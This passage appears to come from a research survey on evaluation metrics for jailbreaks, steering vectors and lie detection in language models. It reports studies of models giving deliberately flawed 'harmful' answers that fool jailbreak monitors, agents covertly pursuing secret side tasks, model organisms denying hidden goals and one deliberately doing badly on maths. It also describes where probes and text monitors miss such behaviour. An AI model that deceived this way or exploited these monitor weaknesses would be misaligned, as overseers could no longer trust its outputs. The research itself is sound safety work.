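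Attacks in low-resource languages, which have little training text, succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by keyword matching and ranked first of the eight. Under the Qwen3 procedure, they succeeded 2.7% of the time and ranked last. When the team read the 50 final answers from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses nor helps. These attacks also ranked first under the fine-tuned classifier, at 62.7%, so replacing keywords with a trained model did not fix the ranking.

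The disagreement extends beyond one family of attacks. Keyword matching and the Qwen3 procedure rank 7 of the 28 pairs of attacks in the same order and 20 in the opposite order, with one tie, for a tau-b of −0.47. Without the low-resource attacks, tau-b is still −0.29. The procedures also differ in how they pick an answer when an attack produces several, so the judge doesn't account for all of the disagreement. The study used small models, didn't repeat the full experiment and claims no statistical significance.

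Luo and colleagues' data contain a similar case. The PAIR attack succeeded on 52% of requests when judged by Llama Guard, ranking second of seven attacks, but on only 7% when judged by Qwen3, ranking sixth. Llama Guard had also guided several of the attack searches, and an attack optimized against a judge tends to score well with that judge.

Comparisons of defenses have the same problem as these rankings of attacks. Long and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I am sorry". This method would give a very low score to a defense that makes a model evasive without an apology, and a very high score to one that makes it apologize before complying.

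A model can also mislead much better judges. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2026) found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains deliberate errors or is otherwise harmless. Every output-based jailbreak monitor it tested misclassified these answers as harmful. An evaluation that relies on such a monitor would count the attack as successful even though the user gained nothing useful, and would rank the model below one that plainly refuses. More capable models were better at writing such answers, so the error may grow as models improve.

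Linear probes on the models' activations reliably detected the false answers. Here the internal metric corrected the behavioral one, the reverse of what happened with the filter that scored harmful intent. Panfilov and colleagues validated their probes on questions where they could verify whether an answer was false, and also used the probes' directions to steer the models. These tests are stronger evidence for the probes than a high AUROC on harmful and benign prompts would be, but they cover one kind of deception and don't show that probes can catch lies in general.

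## Steering, where detecting a concept differs from controlling it

Panfilov and colleagues used the same directions to detect a model's false answers and to steer the model. Many steering methods also rely on a direction that detects a concept to make the model express more of it. But the directions that detect a concept best are often poor at controlling it, and some reliable detectors make the model express less of the concept.

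### Building a steering vector

The simplest steering vector is the difference in means, v = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average activation on texts that express the concept and μ₋ the average on texts that don't. Researchers detect the concept in an activation h with the dot product h·v and steer by adding αv to h. They can use the weights w of a linear probe in the same two ways.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active the feature is, and a decoder vector, which the SAE adds when it rebuilds the activation. Researchers use the encoder vector to detect a concept and the decoder vector to steer the model. To find out what a feature stands for, they usually ask a language model to describe the texts that activate it.

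A probe's weights can point well away from the difference in means, because training rewards anything that helps predict the label. Suppose a concept raises neuron 1 by one unit and leaves neuron 2 alone, but the two neurons share noise (each has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9). If the activations are normally distributed with covariance Σ, the best linear detector is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) ∝ (1, −0.9)

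Subtracting neuron 2 cancels most of the noise and raises AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95. But adding w to the activations lowers neuron 2 almost as much as it raises neuron 1, even though neuron 2 is unrelated to the concept. In *SWORDBENCH*, a benchmark for image models, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) describe such weights as filtering a signal instead of representing it.

### Two rankings of the same methods

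*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts, at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. Each method learned a concept from 144 examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that expressed the concept, and the Gemma model wrote ordinary replies for the other half. The detection test used new passages, including difficult ones that contain a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model answered everyday instructions, and a judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

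The table shows averages over the four layers, with ranks among the eight methods that use a direction for both tasks.

| Method | Source of the direction | Detection AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | averages of the two classes | 0.942 (1st) | 0.239 (2nd) |
| Probe | trained to predict the label | 0.940 (2nd) | 0.098 (7th) |
| ReFT-r1 | trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 (3rd) | 0.543 (1st) |
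| SAE-A | SAE feature with the best AUROC on the examples | 0.917 (4th) | 0.157 (4th) |
| SSV | trained to make concept text more probable | 0.912 (5th) | 0.026 (8th) |
| LAT | main axis of differences between random pairs | 0.712 (6th) | 0.127 (5th) |
| SAE | SAE feature whose label names the concept | 0.695 (7th) | 0.165 (3rd) |
| PCA | main axis of variation in concept text | 0.652 (8th) | 0.105 (6th) |
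| Prompting | none | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | none | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | none | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | none | – | 0.615 |

Difference in means scored highest on detection, although its lead over the probe and ReFT-r1 is not statistically significant. Prompting scored highest on steering, followed by the three kinds of fine-tuning. The two prompting scores come from different procedures, since GPT-4o-mini rated the passages in the detection test, while Gemma was told to include the concept in the steering test.

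The eight ranked methods form 28 pairs. Detection and steering rank 17 pairs in the same order and 11 in the opposite order, for a tau of 0.21. Five of the reversals involve the probe, which detects better than ReFT-r1, SAE-A, LAT, SAE and PCA but steers worse than all of them. Three more involve SSV, which detects better than LAT, SAE and PCA but steers worse than all three. The remaining reversals pair difference in means with ReFT-r1, SAE-A with SAE, and LAT with SAE. Without the probe and SSV, tau rises to 0.60.

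Some of these reversals are fragile. ReFT-r1 detects better than difference in means at three of the four layers and falls behind on average because of the fourth. SAE-A and SAE differ by only 0.008 on steering. SSV's last place may also depend on how researchers train and scale it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested SSV on the smaller Gemma model, at a layer where it had scored 0.001 on steering in Wu and colleagues' tests. With new training data, SSV raised the concept rating by 0.71, more than twice the gain from difference in means (0.31). The overall lack of agreement is more stable, with tau between 0.14 and 0.36 at each of the four layers.

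The probe and difference in means are almost equally good detectors, but difference in means has more than twice the steering score. This is the clearest result, although it isn't a reversal, and it is what the example with two neurons would suggest. Detection was also a fairly easy test. A classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.914, ahead of SSV and nearly level with SAE-A, so a high detection score doesn't show that a method found anything the model uses.

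### Better features for sparse autoencoders

The low steering score for SAEs might be due more to bad labels than to bad features. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic feature descriptions, and they acknowledge that these often name individual words and miss broader ideas. If a label is wrong, steering with the feature produces something other than the concept the judge scores.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labeled features differently, by matching SAE features to the tags users had given Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They counted a feature as detecting its topic in a post if it was active on a large enough share of the post's tokens, then compared these detections with the tags. After dropping rare tags and features with little predicted effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. They steered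 by fixing each feature's activation at a value tuned for that feature.

Steering Gemma-2-9B with SAE features from several of the forums scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. In that benchmark, LoRA reached roughly 0.6 on this model and SAEs scored between 0.14 and 0.19. The new result would put SAEs well above difference in means and close to ReFT-r1, but prompting still did better.

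Part of the original ranking therefore reflected feature choice. In a control experiment, Jørgensen and Hansen gave their selected features the old automatic labels, and these features still steered better than randomly chosen ones, so clearer labels alone can't explain the difference. Dropping the filter for predicted effect on the output made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from matching features to users' tags, which is a detection criterion. Among the features of one SAE, then, those that detected a concept well also tended to steer well.

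But SAE-A also chose features by detection, and its steering score did not improve. One difference is that SAE-A had to find a feature for each of 500 given concepts, while the new procedure could drop any topic without a good match. The new topics were also easier to steer toward, since prompting scored higher on them than on the old concepts. LoRA might have too, but Jørgensen and Hansen reused its score from the earlier benchmark. A fair ranking would require testing every method on the same topics.

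### Directions that suppress the concept they mark

In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found difference-in-means vectors that detect a concept well but suppress it when added to activations. They studied individual attention heads in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The five concepts were corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), wealth-seeking, myopia (a preference for short-term rewards), refusal and truthfulness.

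Let g(α) be the average concept score of a model's answers at steering strength α, over the range of strengths where the answers remain usable. An inverted steering vector meets three conditions, each with its own threshold:

- its AUROC as a detector is high, with concept text scoring higher
- the highest g(α) for α ≤ 0 is well above the lowest g(α) for α ≥ 0
- the rank correlation between α and g(α) is strongly negative

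One head in Qwen 2.5 14B detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, but each increase in the steering strength α made the model less wealth-seeking (rank correlation −1). A regular steering vector with the same high AUROC would make the model more wealth-seeking.

Torop and colleagues picked three strong inverted vectors and three strong regular ones for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, then rechecked them on new data. The 45 inverted vectors show that the effect is widespread across models and concepts, but because the team looked for extreme cases, they can't be used to estimate what share of good detectors are inverted.

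Adding v always raises the concept score in the head itself, since (h + αv)·v = h·v + α‖v‖², but the effect on the output depends on what later layers do with the head's signal. A head might respond to a concept by sending later layers a signal that suppresses it, much as a sprinkler responds to a fire by putting it out. Strengthening that signal would then weaken the concept in the output. Torop and colleagues have not established that this is the mechanism, but they found that the reversal is visible in later heads before the model generates any text.

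Their test steers one head and watches the later heads that also detect the concept. For each later head, with activation h′ and its own difference in means v′, they compute

response(α) = average change in h′·v′ / standard deviation of h′·v′ without steering

They fit a line to the response as α varies and average the slopes over the later heads. They call this average the spoof score. It is positive if steering makes later heads register more of the concept and negative if it makes them register less. Like an intervention test, the method changes activations, but it measures the effect on other activations instead of on outputs, so it needs no generated text or judge. On the 90 selected vectors, the score separated inverted from regular ones with an AUROC of 0.91. Its sign alone classified 82% correctly, though it may do worse on vectors with weaker effects.

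The team used the spoof score to correct Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), an established method that picks the heads with the highest detection AUROC and pushes them all toward the concept. Pushing inverted heads this way counteracts the effect of the others. Flipping the direction for heads with a negative spoof score improved the result in 27 of 30 experiments, which covered promoting and suppressing each concept in each model. The gains ranged from 0.9% to 138%. All three failures were on Qwen. When the aim was to make Qwen more truthful, for example, ordinary ITI scored 0.91 and the corrected version 0.86.

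Ranking heads by AUROC therefore mixes the strongest promoters of a concept with some of its strongest suppressors. Researchers can often fix this by correcting only the sign of the vectors. A sign change would not help the probe in the earlier comparison if it fails because it pushes on unrelated neurons.

### Predicting which vectors will work

Trying every steering vector at every strength is slow, so researchers would like to predict steering success from the activations alone. Two studies appear to disagree about whether this is possible.

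Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, deception, writing styles and impressions of famous people. They found no relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and the average trait score under steering (Pearson −0.045, Spearman −0.122, neither distinguishable from zero). They had expected vectors to work better when the examples were further apart.

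*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens to predict how well steering will work. The logit lens applies a model's final readout to the activations of an earlier layer. For 24 concepts with two possible answers each, Billa measured the share of prompts for which this early readout already gave the correct next token. Across five models, the highest share at any layer correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest increase in the target token's probability that steering achieved.

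Both findings can hold because they concern different properties of a vector. If u is the readout vector for a token and d is the steering vector, then, ignoring the final normalization and any layers in between, adding d changes the token's logit by

u·d = ‖u‖ × ‖d‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. The separation between two groups of examples is the length ‖d‖. The logit lens is informative about the angle. A long vector nearly perpendicular to u barely changes the logit, while a short one that points the same way can change it a lot. If the angle varies greatly from one behavior to another, length alone will predict very little.

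Billa has direct evidence that steering can fail at a layer even when a probe can separate the examples there. On Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe classified the examples with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers did nothing. At layer 13, the middle of the network, the early readout never gave the right answer, and steering prompts about London toward Paris had no effect. When steered at layer 22, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

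Length also has problems of its own as a predictor. If researchers don't rescale the vector, a larger separation means a stronger push at the same α. Bas and Novak found that trait scores rise with steering strength, peak and then fall, so a longer vector can easily overshoot. Small samples also inflate the length. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the expected squared length of the estimated vector is

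‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² + tr(Σ₊)/n₊ + tr(Σ₋)/n₋

where μ₊ and μ₋ are now the true averages, Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances of the two groups, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The last two terms are noise. This fits another of their results, that adding examples made the separation smaller and the steering better.

The reconciliation is incomplete, however. Bas and Novak describe the separation between positive and negative examples in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores. If they used trait scores, their result does not test an internal metric. The two studies also measured success differently, one by a judge's rating of whole answers and the other by the probability of a single token.

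The logit lens also doesn't explain why some traits are easy to steer in the middle of a network. For the factual concepts Billa examined, the early readout was useless for the first 70–80% of layers in four models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Yet when Bas and Novak steered that model at layer 15 of 32, personality traits scored 90.8 out of 100, slightly above the 87.9 from prompting. Later layers must be using the vector to change the output in a way that a direct readout would miss. The spoof score is meant to detect such indirect effects, but no one has tested it on these 50 behaviors.

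Even for single tokens, the predictor's headline correlation partly reflects easy cases. Steering hardly works for concepts that the early readout never gets right, which guarantees some correlation. Among concepts with a share above 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, though it stays above 0.8 on the other three models. The predictor also did poorly on the pronoun "she", which had a share of 0.50. Steering barely raised the pronoun's probability, which was already about 0.4.

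### Side effects produce more rankings

A vector can produce the intended concept and still damage the model. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the concept rating and on eleven side effects. These include fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests. For each side effect, they divided the loss in performance by the metric's full range, then averaged the eleven results.

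No activation steering method expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage on this average. A-PSR, which learns to imitate the effect of a prompt on activations, came closest to an exception. On Gemma-2-9B it raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, with damage averaging 12% of each metric's range. Prompting's position didn't depend much on giving the side effects equal weight. In more than 99.8% of a million random sets of weights, no other method beat prompting on both concept and side effects. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, that figure fell to about 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one.

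The ranking of the methods depends on which of the eleven side effects is measured. Yang and colleagues ranked the methods separately by each side effect and calculated the Spearman correlation between each pair of rankings. Agreement was mixed on the 2-billion-parameter model and generally stronger on the 9-billion-parameter one. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the smaller model already fails so many test questions that steering can't make its scores much worse. The exception was refusal of harmless requests, which correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other metrics. A plausible reason is that steering can make a model less likely to refuse any request, even a harmful one, and fewer refusals count as an improvement on that metric.

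In their results for thirteen methods on the smaller model, the ranking depends on which side effect is measured. Loss of relevance and loss of fluency put 50 pairs of methods in the same order and 27 in the opposite order, with one tie, for a tau-b of 0.30. Nine of the reversals involve difference in means, which kept answers more relevant than every method except prompting but less fluent than ten of the methods did. Ranking the same methods by concept gain and by preserved relevance gives a tau-b of −0.27, so methods that express a concept more strongly tend to pull answers further off topic.

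All of these rankings come from behavioral metrics, and such rankings can also change from one model to the next. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose one strength for each method and kept it fixed. On a hallucination test, ITI beat contrastive activation addition, a form of difference in means, by 0.88 to 0.84 on Llama-2-7B-Chat but lost by 0.78 to 0.88 on Gemma-7B. Changing the prompt also weakened steering. Asking Llama to play a role lowered the contrastive method's control score from 0.78 to 0.67.

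### Erasing a concept without detecting it well

Steering can also remove a concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this in image models by deleting the part of each activation that lies along a unit vector v:

h̄ = h − (v·h)v

One of their tests uses photographs with a watermark that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. They also have the same photographs without the watermark, so they can measure what fraction of the lost accuracy is still missing after they erase the watermark's direction. A value of 0 means full recovery, and 1 means no improvement. They measure detection by F1, which combines the share of watermarked images that a detector flags with the share of flagged images that have the watermark.

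| Method | Detection F1 (husky / church) | Lost accuracy still missing (husky / church) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.89 / 0.97 | 0.39 / 0.69 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.49 / 0.66 |
| AurA (weights each neuron by its own AUROC) | 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.11 / 0.49 |
| Difference in medians | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.09 / 0.15 |
| Difference in means | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.11 / 0.19 |
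| LAT | 0.51 / 0.54 | 0.04 / 0.15 |

LAT was the worst detector of the six methods and the best or joint best at removing the watermark. On the church photographs, the two metrics rank 13 of the 15 pairs of methods in opposite orders, agree on one pair, and have one tie, for a tau-b of −0.83. On the husky photographs, tau-b is −0.50. These values exclude PCA, which detected poorly and made the classifier's errors much worse. Including it raises them to −0.29 and −0.05. Several methods have identical scores on the church photographs, which suggests that a few images determine the ranking.

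The sign of v may explain why LAT can erase a concept it barely detects. Replacing v with −v in the formula leaves h̄ unchanged but turns a good detector into a bad one. LAT finds an axis of variation without determining which end stands for the concept, so its vector could point the wrong way and still erase the concept equally well. LAT also had the advantage of training on matched pairs of images with and without the change. Even so, erasing its direction reduced the classifier's accuracy on images with added noise or blur.

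On ordinary photographs of faces, the support vector machine detects the concept better than difference in means does (AUROC 0.88 against 0.83). Erasing its direction also lowers accuracy on images without the concept by only 0.02 percentage points, compared with 15.3 points for difference in means. But this doesn't show that the erasure worked, because a method that removes almost nothing also does almost no damage. Zaigrajew and colleagues could not measure how much of the concept was removed, since these photographs have no matched copies. In the watermark test, where they could measure both removal and damage, the support vector machine did no damage but failed to restore 39% to 69% of the lost accuracy.

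## Deception detection by activations and by text

A direction that marks a concept without controlling it makes a poor steering vector, but it may still make a good lie detector, which only has to separate lies from honest answers. A probe detects lies by scoring a model's activations as it answers, which makes its score a static internal metric. A text monitor is a language model that reads the transcript and rates how suspicious it is, so its score is a behavioral metric. Probes did better than text monitors on the deliberately flawed answers that Panfilov and colleagues studied, but on other lies, which method does better varies.

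### Establishing that a model lied

Most of this research counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. It is harder to check what a model believes than whether its statement is true. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, give the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce it as a reflex.

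Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The conversation may state the fact clearly, for instance in the output of a tool. The model may give one answer to a neutral question and the opposite answer when the prompt gives it a reason to. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact. They call a falsehood contextual if the conversation alone shows that the model knows better, and introspective if showing this requires further knowledge about the model. If an agent reports that tests passed after its tools showed that they failed, the falsehood is contextual. A false denial of a hidden goal is introspective, because nobody can tell from the denial whether the model has the goal.

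Labels for introspective falsehoods are often wrong. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked open models questions neutrally, asked again under pressure, and treated contradictions as candidate lies. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs that would make their statements lies. A detector can therefore score badly on a test because the test's labels are wrong.

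Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the labels introduces some circularity. Showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that some method has already detected. Their 13 organisms state the hidden belief in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and deny it in the answer. The team also checked that the belief affected other tasks. For example, they asked organisms trained to believe that the user is female to translate the user's sentences into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Across such tasks, the organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the gender they had been trained to assume 78% of the time.

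### What a text monitor can miss

Introspective falsehoods limit how well a text monitor can do. If every lie in a test has an honest counterpart with exactly the same text, the monitor's scores have the same distribution for both groups, so its AUROC is 0.5 (counting ties as half) however capable it is. A probe can do better because activations depend on the model's weights as well as the text. For contextual falsehoods, both detectors have the evidence they need, so either could rank first and the gap should be small.

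In practice a monitor also sees the question, which can help it detect a lie even when the reply gives nothing away. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, an account of a lie-detection contest in July 2026, describes a test with 120 trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B had answered half of them correctly five times out of five, and the other half wrongly every time. The researchers paired every question with the same reply, a claim not to know the answer, so half of the replies count as lies. Three text judges still separated the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

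The judges apparently used their own knowledge to estimate Gemma's. For the judge Qwen 3.5 9B, whether it could answer a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. Once questions were grouped by whether the judge could answer them, the separation that remained within groups was indistinguishable from chance. Language models learn from much of the same text, so one model's knowledge of trivia is a fair predictor of another's. This method would not reveal a goal that a developer has trained into only one model.

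### Agents with a secret task

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts labeled for contextual falsehoods. Most transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. The team compared four probe designs. The linear and MLP (small neural network) ensembles train a separate classifier at each of six layers and average the scores. The EFC and axial probes combine activations across layers and tokens. To score a new answer, the team appends a follow-up question, runs the probe once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No", and takes the difference between the two scores, which cancels out anything that shifts both equally.

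The probes were tested on two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which an agent works on a user's task while following secret instructions to do a second one. A detector has to distinguish the steps an agent takes after starting the secret task from its earlier steps and from the steps of honest agents. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. On BashArena the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. One would expect gaps this small when the transcript contains most of the evidence.

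The gap is much larger at the low false positive rates that a deployed monitor needs. The table gives each detector's AUROC on BashArena and the share of secret-task steps it caught at a 1% false positive rate. The self-monitor is the agent's own model reading the transcript as text.

| Agent | EFC probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Self-monitor | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980 / 73% | 0.976 / 35% | 0.957 / 42% | 0.937 / 0% |
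| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972 / 66% | 0.967 / 51% | 0.866 / 0% | 0.924 / 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991 / 92% | 0.967 / 48% | 0.978 / 76% | 0.957 / 0% |

On Qwen3.5-397B, the probe leads Haiku by only 0.004 in AUROC but detects twice as many deceptive steps at a 1% false positive rate. The two measures also rank Haiku and the self-monitor in opposite orders on that agent. Sol's detection rates of zero occur because it gave the maximum score to 4.6% to 11.9% of innocent steps, counting requests that its provider's safety filter blocked. Any threshold that flagged a step would therefore exceed the 1% limit on false positives.

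Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high for long tasks. Honest episodes with Qwen3.5-397B averaged about 78 steps, so if false alarms were spread evenly, there would be about 0.8 per honest episode.

The comparison also favors the probes because the text monitors were given neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, which contains the secret instructions, whereas the probes used the activations of a model that had received them. A monitor with access to the reasoning might have done as well as the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues left such monitors out because they expect that future models' reasoning may stop being a reliable guide. Even without that access, Sol slightly outperformed the best probe for Kimi K3 on SHADE-Arena, catching 65.1% of secret-task steps at the 1% rate compared with 64.5%.

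### Two results on hidden goals

Probes should have a clearer advantage over text-based detection when a model makes false statements about itself. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one has it. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same structure. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, but the organisms have different weights, so differences unrelated to lying may have contributed.

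To avoid that problem, the team ran a test within single organisms, comparing each of eight organisms' denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The axial probe's AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 0.997 for five organisms. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for two that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately does badly on mathematics questions. The team had trained the probes only on contextual falsehoods, so this is good evidence that what they learned carries over to introspective falsehoods.

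This result is weaker evidence that activations are necessary. The team also computed a self-report score, the log-probability the model gives to admitting a falsehood minus the log-probability it gives to denying it. This score is a behavioral metric because it uses only output probabilities. Its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. The limit on text monitors applies when a different model reads a fixed transcript. Someone who can question the suspect model and see its output probabilities has another source of evidence. On the agent benchmarks, though, the best probe caught more secret-task steps at a 1% false positive rate than the self-report score did.

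Cooney and colleagues had earlier found that probes did poorly on hidden goals. They compared four detectors. The Apollo probe, named after the lab that developed it, averages a linear probe's score over the tokens of an answer. For their own did-you-lie probe, they ask the model whether it lied and read the activations at its yes-or-no answer. The third detector is a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's replies to 50 unrelated questions. The last is a text judge that can also read the chain of thought. The figures below are medians, with results on prompted lies from the same base models for comparison. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed.

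| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted → trained | AUROC: prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | trained: 0.82 | – |

Every pair of the first three detectors changes order between prompted and trained lies, on both measures. The did-you-lie probe goes from last to first on balanced accuracy. A developer who chose a detector by its results on prompted lies would have picked one that does little better than guessing on trained lies. The judge leads partly because the team kept only model organisms and answers whose reasoning revealed the belief.

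The detectors also failed for different reasons. When the team produced the gender secret with a system prompt instead of training, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so they fail on this style of lie whether it comes from prompting or training. The did-you-lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

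The two studies reached opposite conclusions even though seven of the eight organisms in the later one come from Cooney and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the metric, because AUROC doesn't depend on the probe's threshold. The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 means it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold, set on ordinary instructions, was in the wrong place for these models. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used larger probes and far more varied training data, and they took the difference between "Yes" and "No" replies, which removes shifts that would otherwise add noise. The rise in median AUROC from 0.75 to about 0.91 suggests that the probes improved too, although the two medians cover different sets of organisms.

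The probe's failure on the mathematics organism is hard to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the organism may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked, in which case the probe should not flag its denial. When they first put an example of the behavior into the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Their choice of test cases is some evidence against this explanation, since they kept only denials that a monitor reading the chain of thought had flagged as lies. But the organism had also been trained on written reasoning, and may have been reciting it. Researchers need evidence of the belief that doesn't come from the probe, because otherwise they could attribute every miss to a missing belief, and no result would count against the probe.

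Another model organism promotes a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers but behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials with enterprise customers, at a 2% false positive rate, but only 2% of those with free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that doesn't have the goal of promoting the provider.

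### Rankings that move with the test data

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built the Apollo probe in 2025. They instructed a model to be honest or deceptive, then gave it simple facts to state. They cut off the end of each statement so the words didn't reveal whether it was true, and trained a linear probe to predict which instruction the model had received. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found and corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and got 73.2%.

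A larger problem is that the result depends on the dataset. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. Its AUROC was 0.984 on one and 0.374 on another, with a mean of 0.689. The low score came from MASK, a benchmark in which the prompt gives the model a motive to lie about facts it knows. One prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, and the probe flagged a truthful answer to it as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the assigned role calls for a lie, which would explain a score below 0.5.

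They then trained 2,000 probes with different pairs of instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. How much variance a factor explains depends on how widely researchers vary it, and instructions can differ far more than the three layers the team tried on Gemma. Even so, two linear probes trained with the same method can be very different detectors if their instructions differ.

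Choosing the best instructions on a small validation set raised the mean AUROC only from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best of 16 specialized probes separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice relied on the test labels. To check whether the choice was repeatable, the team split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The rank correlation between halves averaged 0.69, ranging from 0.20 on one dataset to 0.99 on another. Rankings within a dataset are therefore fairly repeatable on the whole, so sampling noise alone can't explain why they change between datasets.

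Wider comparisons give similar results. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers six settings with both prompted and trained lies. Cooney and colleagues report that both Apollo-style probes and the unrelated-questions method had balanced accuracy close to chance in many of these settings. The July 2026 contest used three model families and two datasets inspired by Liars' Bench, Iris and Notus. EleutherAI reports these AUROCs for the organizers' text judge and their three probes.

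| Detector | Iris: Nemotron | Iris: Qwen | Iris: Gemma | Notus: Nemotron | Notus: Qwen | Notus: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text judge | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 |
| Mean probe | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.464 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.507 | 0.480 | 0.583 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.491 | 0.854 | 0.338 | 0.507 | 0.495 | 0.705 |

The text judge ranks first in three columns, and each probe ranks first in one. On Gemma, changing the dataset reverses the order of five of the six pairs of detectors (tau = −0.67) and moves the did-you-lie probe from last to first. Reversing the sign of that probe's score would raise its AUROC on Iris from 0.338 to 0.662, but knowing when to do that requires labeled lies of the same kind. EleutherAI later ran five of its own linear probes on a wider collection of datasets, and each probe scored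 significantly below chance on at least one dataset.

More training data has not made the order of probe designs stable either. At a 1% false positive rate on SHADE-Arena, the four designs of Hollinsworth and colleagues caught these shares of secret-task steps:

| Probe | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| EFC | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Axial | 61.2% | 29.9% |
| MLP ensemble | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Linear ensemble | 16.4% | 45.6% |

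The two rankings are exact opposites, so tau is −1. EFC and axial are nearly tied on both models, but they switch places with the ensembles by a wide margin. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend the EFC and axial designs, but following that advice for Nemotron-3 Ultra on this benchmark would lose about a third of the detections.

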